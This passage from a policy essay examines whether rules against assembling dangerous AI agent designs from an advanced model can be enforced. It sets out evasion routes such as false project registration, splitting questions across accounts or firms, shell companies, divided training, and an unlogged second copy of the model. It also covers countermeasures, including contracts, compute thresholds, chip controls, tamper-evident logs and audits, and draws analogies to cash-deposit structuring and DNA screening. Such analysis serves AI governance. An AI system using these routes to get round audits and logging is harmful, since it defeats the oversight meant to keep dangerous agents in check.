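The holder can evade this by registering a permitted agent, such as one for customer service, and changing the agent's purpose after getting the answers. A large company could also register several real projects that each cover a few parts of the design.

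A stated project is more useful as a promise that the supplier can enforce. Under the contract for OpenAI's cyber programme, false information in the application is a material breach. Customers may use the service only for approved purposes and through approved accounts, may not share or sell access without consent, and must report suspected misuse. Most must also cover OpenAI's costs if forbidden use leads to a third-party claim. With such a contract, the supplier doesn't have to prove the purpose of any single question. These terms would deter an established company, but a shell company with no assets has little to lose.

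Extending this system to all programming questions would place a heavy burden on users. Firms would have to disclose unannounced products to a supplier that might compete with them, and hobbyists often couldn't say what they were building until they had finished.

Anthropic goes further with security firms that serve customers. In what it calls a managed service, the firm's staff question the model and review the results, and the customer receives only the finished work, not the model's raw output. If an oracle's supplier worked this way, its staff would know the client's project and could refuse to hand over separate pieces, which would make joining the answers much harder. However, the service would cost far more than a chat window, and a large holder could hire several firms for different parts, as companies with no forbidden project often do.

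### Controls on building and running the agent

Controls on how answers are used make it harder to test and run the design after someone has the answers. They apply to the agent itself, so nobody has to guess why someone asked about agent memory.

These controls do little to stop a simple loop around an existing model. The loop runs on an ordinary laptop, and if the user has downloaded the model, no outside party is involved. If the loop calls a supplier's model over the internet, the supplier can stop the agent by closing the user's account, provided that it recognises the agent and the user has no second account.

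Training a large new model is much easier to detect. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, and the developer must notify the European Commission. Doing that many calculations in 100 days would take about 2,900 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. Officials can find a building with that many chips through its electricity supply or the purchase of the chips. Anthropic, which supports export controls on advanced chips, argues that restricting chips limits both the training of new models and large-scale distillation.

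A holder who adapts an existing model may need only a small fraction of that computing power and so stay below the threshold. A large organisation could also divide the training between several data centres, though this is usually slower. The AI Act counts the total computation for a model, so in principle it covers divided training, but an inspector would still have to find out that the sites were working on the same model. Stricter reporting would require cloud companies to know more about their customers' work and make it harder for universities and small firms to get computing power.

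A government could also require permits for certain agents and have other services check those permits. A wholesaler's website might accept automatic orders only from programs with a valid permit. The shop agent would then have to pass as a human customer, which it could do by controlling a browser. Every honest shop with automatic restocking would also need a permit. A state that wanted to run a forbidden agent could issue itself a permit.

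### Cash deposits, DNA orders and secret compilations

Banks have faced a similar problem for decades. In the United States, a bank must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. It must count several transactions on the same day as one if it knows they are by or for the same person. In the 1980s, the gambler Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino in Reno $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. He avoided a report by going from bank to bank and buying cheques for less than $10,000 each.

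Congress had made it a crime in 1986 to split transactions to avoid a report. The Supreme Court reversed Ratzlaf's conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved that he knew splitting was illegal. Congress removed the need to prove this later that year, so splitting legally earned money to avoid the report is also a crime.

The law makes splitting deposits risky, but it often catches the wrong people. In 2017, the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of cases in which tax investigators had seized money over split deposits, and found that the money came from a legal source in about nine out of ten. Nobody knows how many people split their deposits without being noticed.

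A similar law for oracles would be harder to apply because answers about memory and planning, unlike sums of money, have no common unit in which to add them up. A series of deposits just below $10,000 also looks deliberate, but most programmers ask about one part at a time because that is how they work, so the order of their questions is poor evidence of intent to evade.

Companies that make DNA compare customers' orders with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms. In guidance issued in 2023, the US health department also asks them to look for smaller pieces that a customer could join into such a sequence. A supplier can check the orders it receives, but it doesn't normally see what a customer has bought elsewhere. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders for pieces of a dangerous virus.

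This was a poor result on a task that is in some ways easier than detecting a split agent design. DNA suppliers have a list of dangerous sequences, and pieces fit together only if their sequences match. A supplier of answers has neither advantage. But screening was largely voluntary, so some of the failures may reflect careless suppliers rather than the limits of careful screening.

The rule on government secrets is closest to a ban on agent designs, because it can restrict a combination of facts without restricting the individual facts. President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 allows US officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if it reveals a connection that the separate facts do not, and if that connection meets the usual standards for secrecy. Only people with a security clearance can then see the compiled document, and they risk losing their jobs or being prosecuted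 if they disclose it.

Officials cannot use the order to stop an outsider from making the same compilation, and there is no good measure of how often the order prevents harm. A 1979 case, brought under a different law on nuclear secrets, suggests how hard such information is to contain. The journalist Howard Morland worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. A court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing his article, but the government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

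A ban on possessing an assembled agent design could still work inside a large organisation. The organisation can spread the questions over hundreds of employees who don't know their purpose, but some people have to combine the answers and test the result. They know what they are building, and any of them could report it, whereas someone who holds a design alone has no colleagues who might.

### When the holder runs the oracle

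A government or AI laboratory with its own oracle does not need to split the design into harmless-looking questions, because it also controls the filter, the logs and the identity checks. A ban binds such an owner only if an outside party controls something the owner needs.

The outside party might control access, for example by hosting the oracle in its own data centre or keeping a cryptographic key that the model needs to start. The oracle's holder would then be a customer again and could split its questions like any other customer. Few laboratories or governments would accept this arrangement for their most valuable system.

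Hardware controls work best before the holder has enough hardware. A chip manufacturer or a foreign government can refuse further deliveries, but the chips already in the holder's data centre will usually keep working. They may be enough to run an oracle and a simple agent even if they are too few to train a new one.

An auditor could require a log that the holder cannot secretly alter. In a common method, each entry includes a short mathematical fingerprint of the previous entry. If the auditor regularly receives the latest fingerprint, the holder cannot delete or change an old question without causing a mismatch. But the holder could run a second copy of the oracle that keeps no log. To detect this, the auditor could compare the number of logged answers with the number the computers could have produced. That comparison might reveal a large hidden training run, but not a few thousand questions.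 If the computers can produce a billion answers a day, a project of 2,000 questions uses 0.0002% of one day's capacity.

Even with a complete log, the auditor would have to decide what the questions were for, which would be hard because an AI laboratory's engineers design agents as part of their normal work. The auditor would learn more by inspecting the agents the laboratory trains and runs, and by interviewing the people who build them.

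The auditor must also be independent. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies plan to set up a standards body without government oversight by early 2027. It could help by agreeing on rules for logs and inspections, but it would not bind a member that wanted to break those rules if members could overrule it or leave.

A state can order an auditor on its own territory to keep quiet, so an effective audit of a state's oracle would probably require foreign inspectors under a treaty. A state that rents its oracle is easier to restrain than one that runs its own copy of a model, because the supplier can cut it off. Under the terms of OpenAI's cyber programme, for example, government users may work only in support of an approved mission, and the company can suspend their access.
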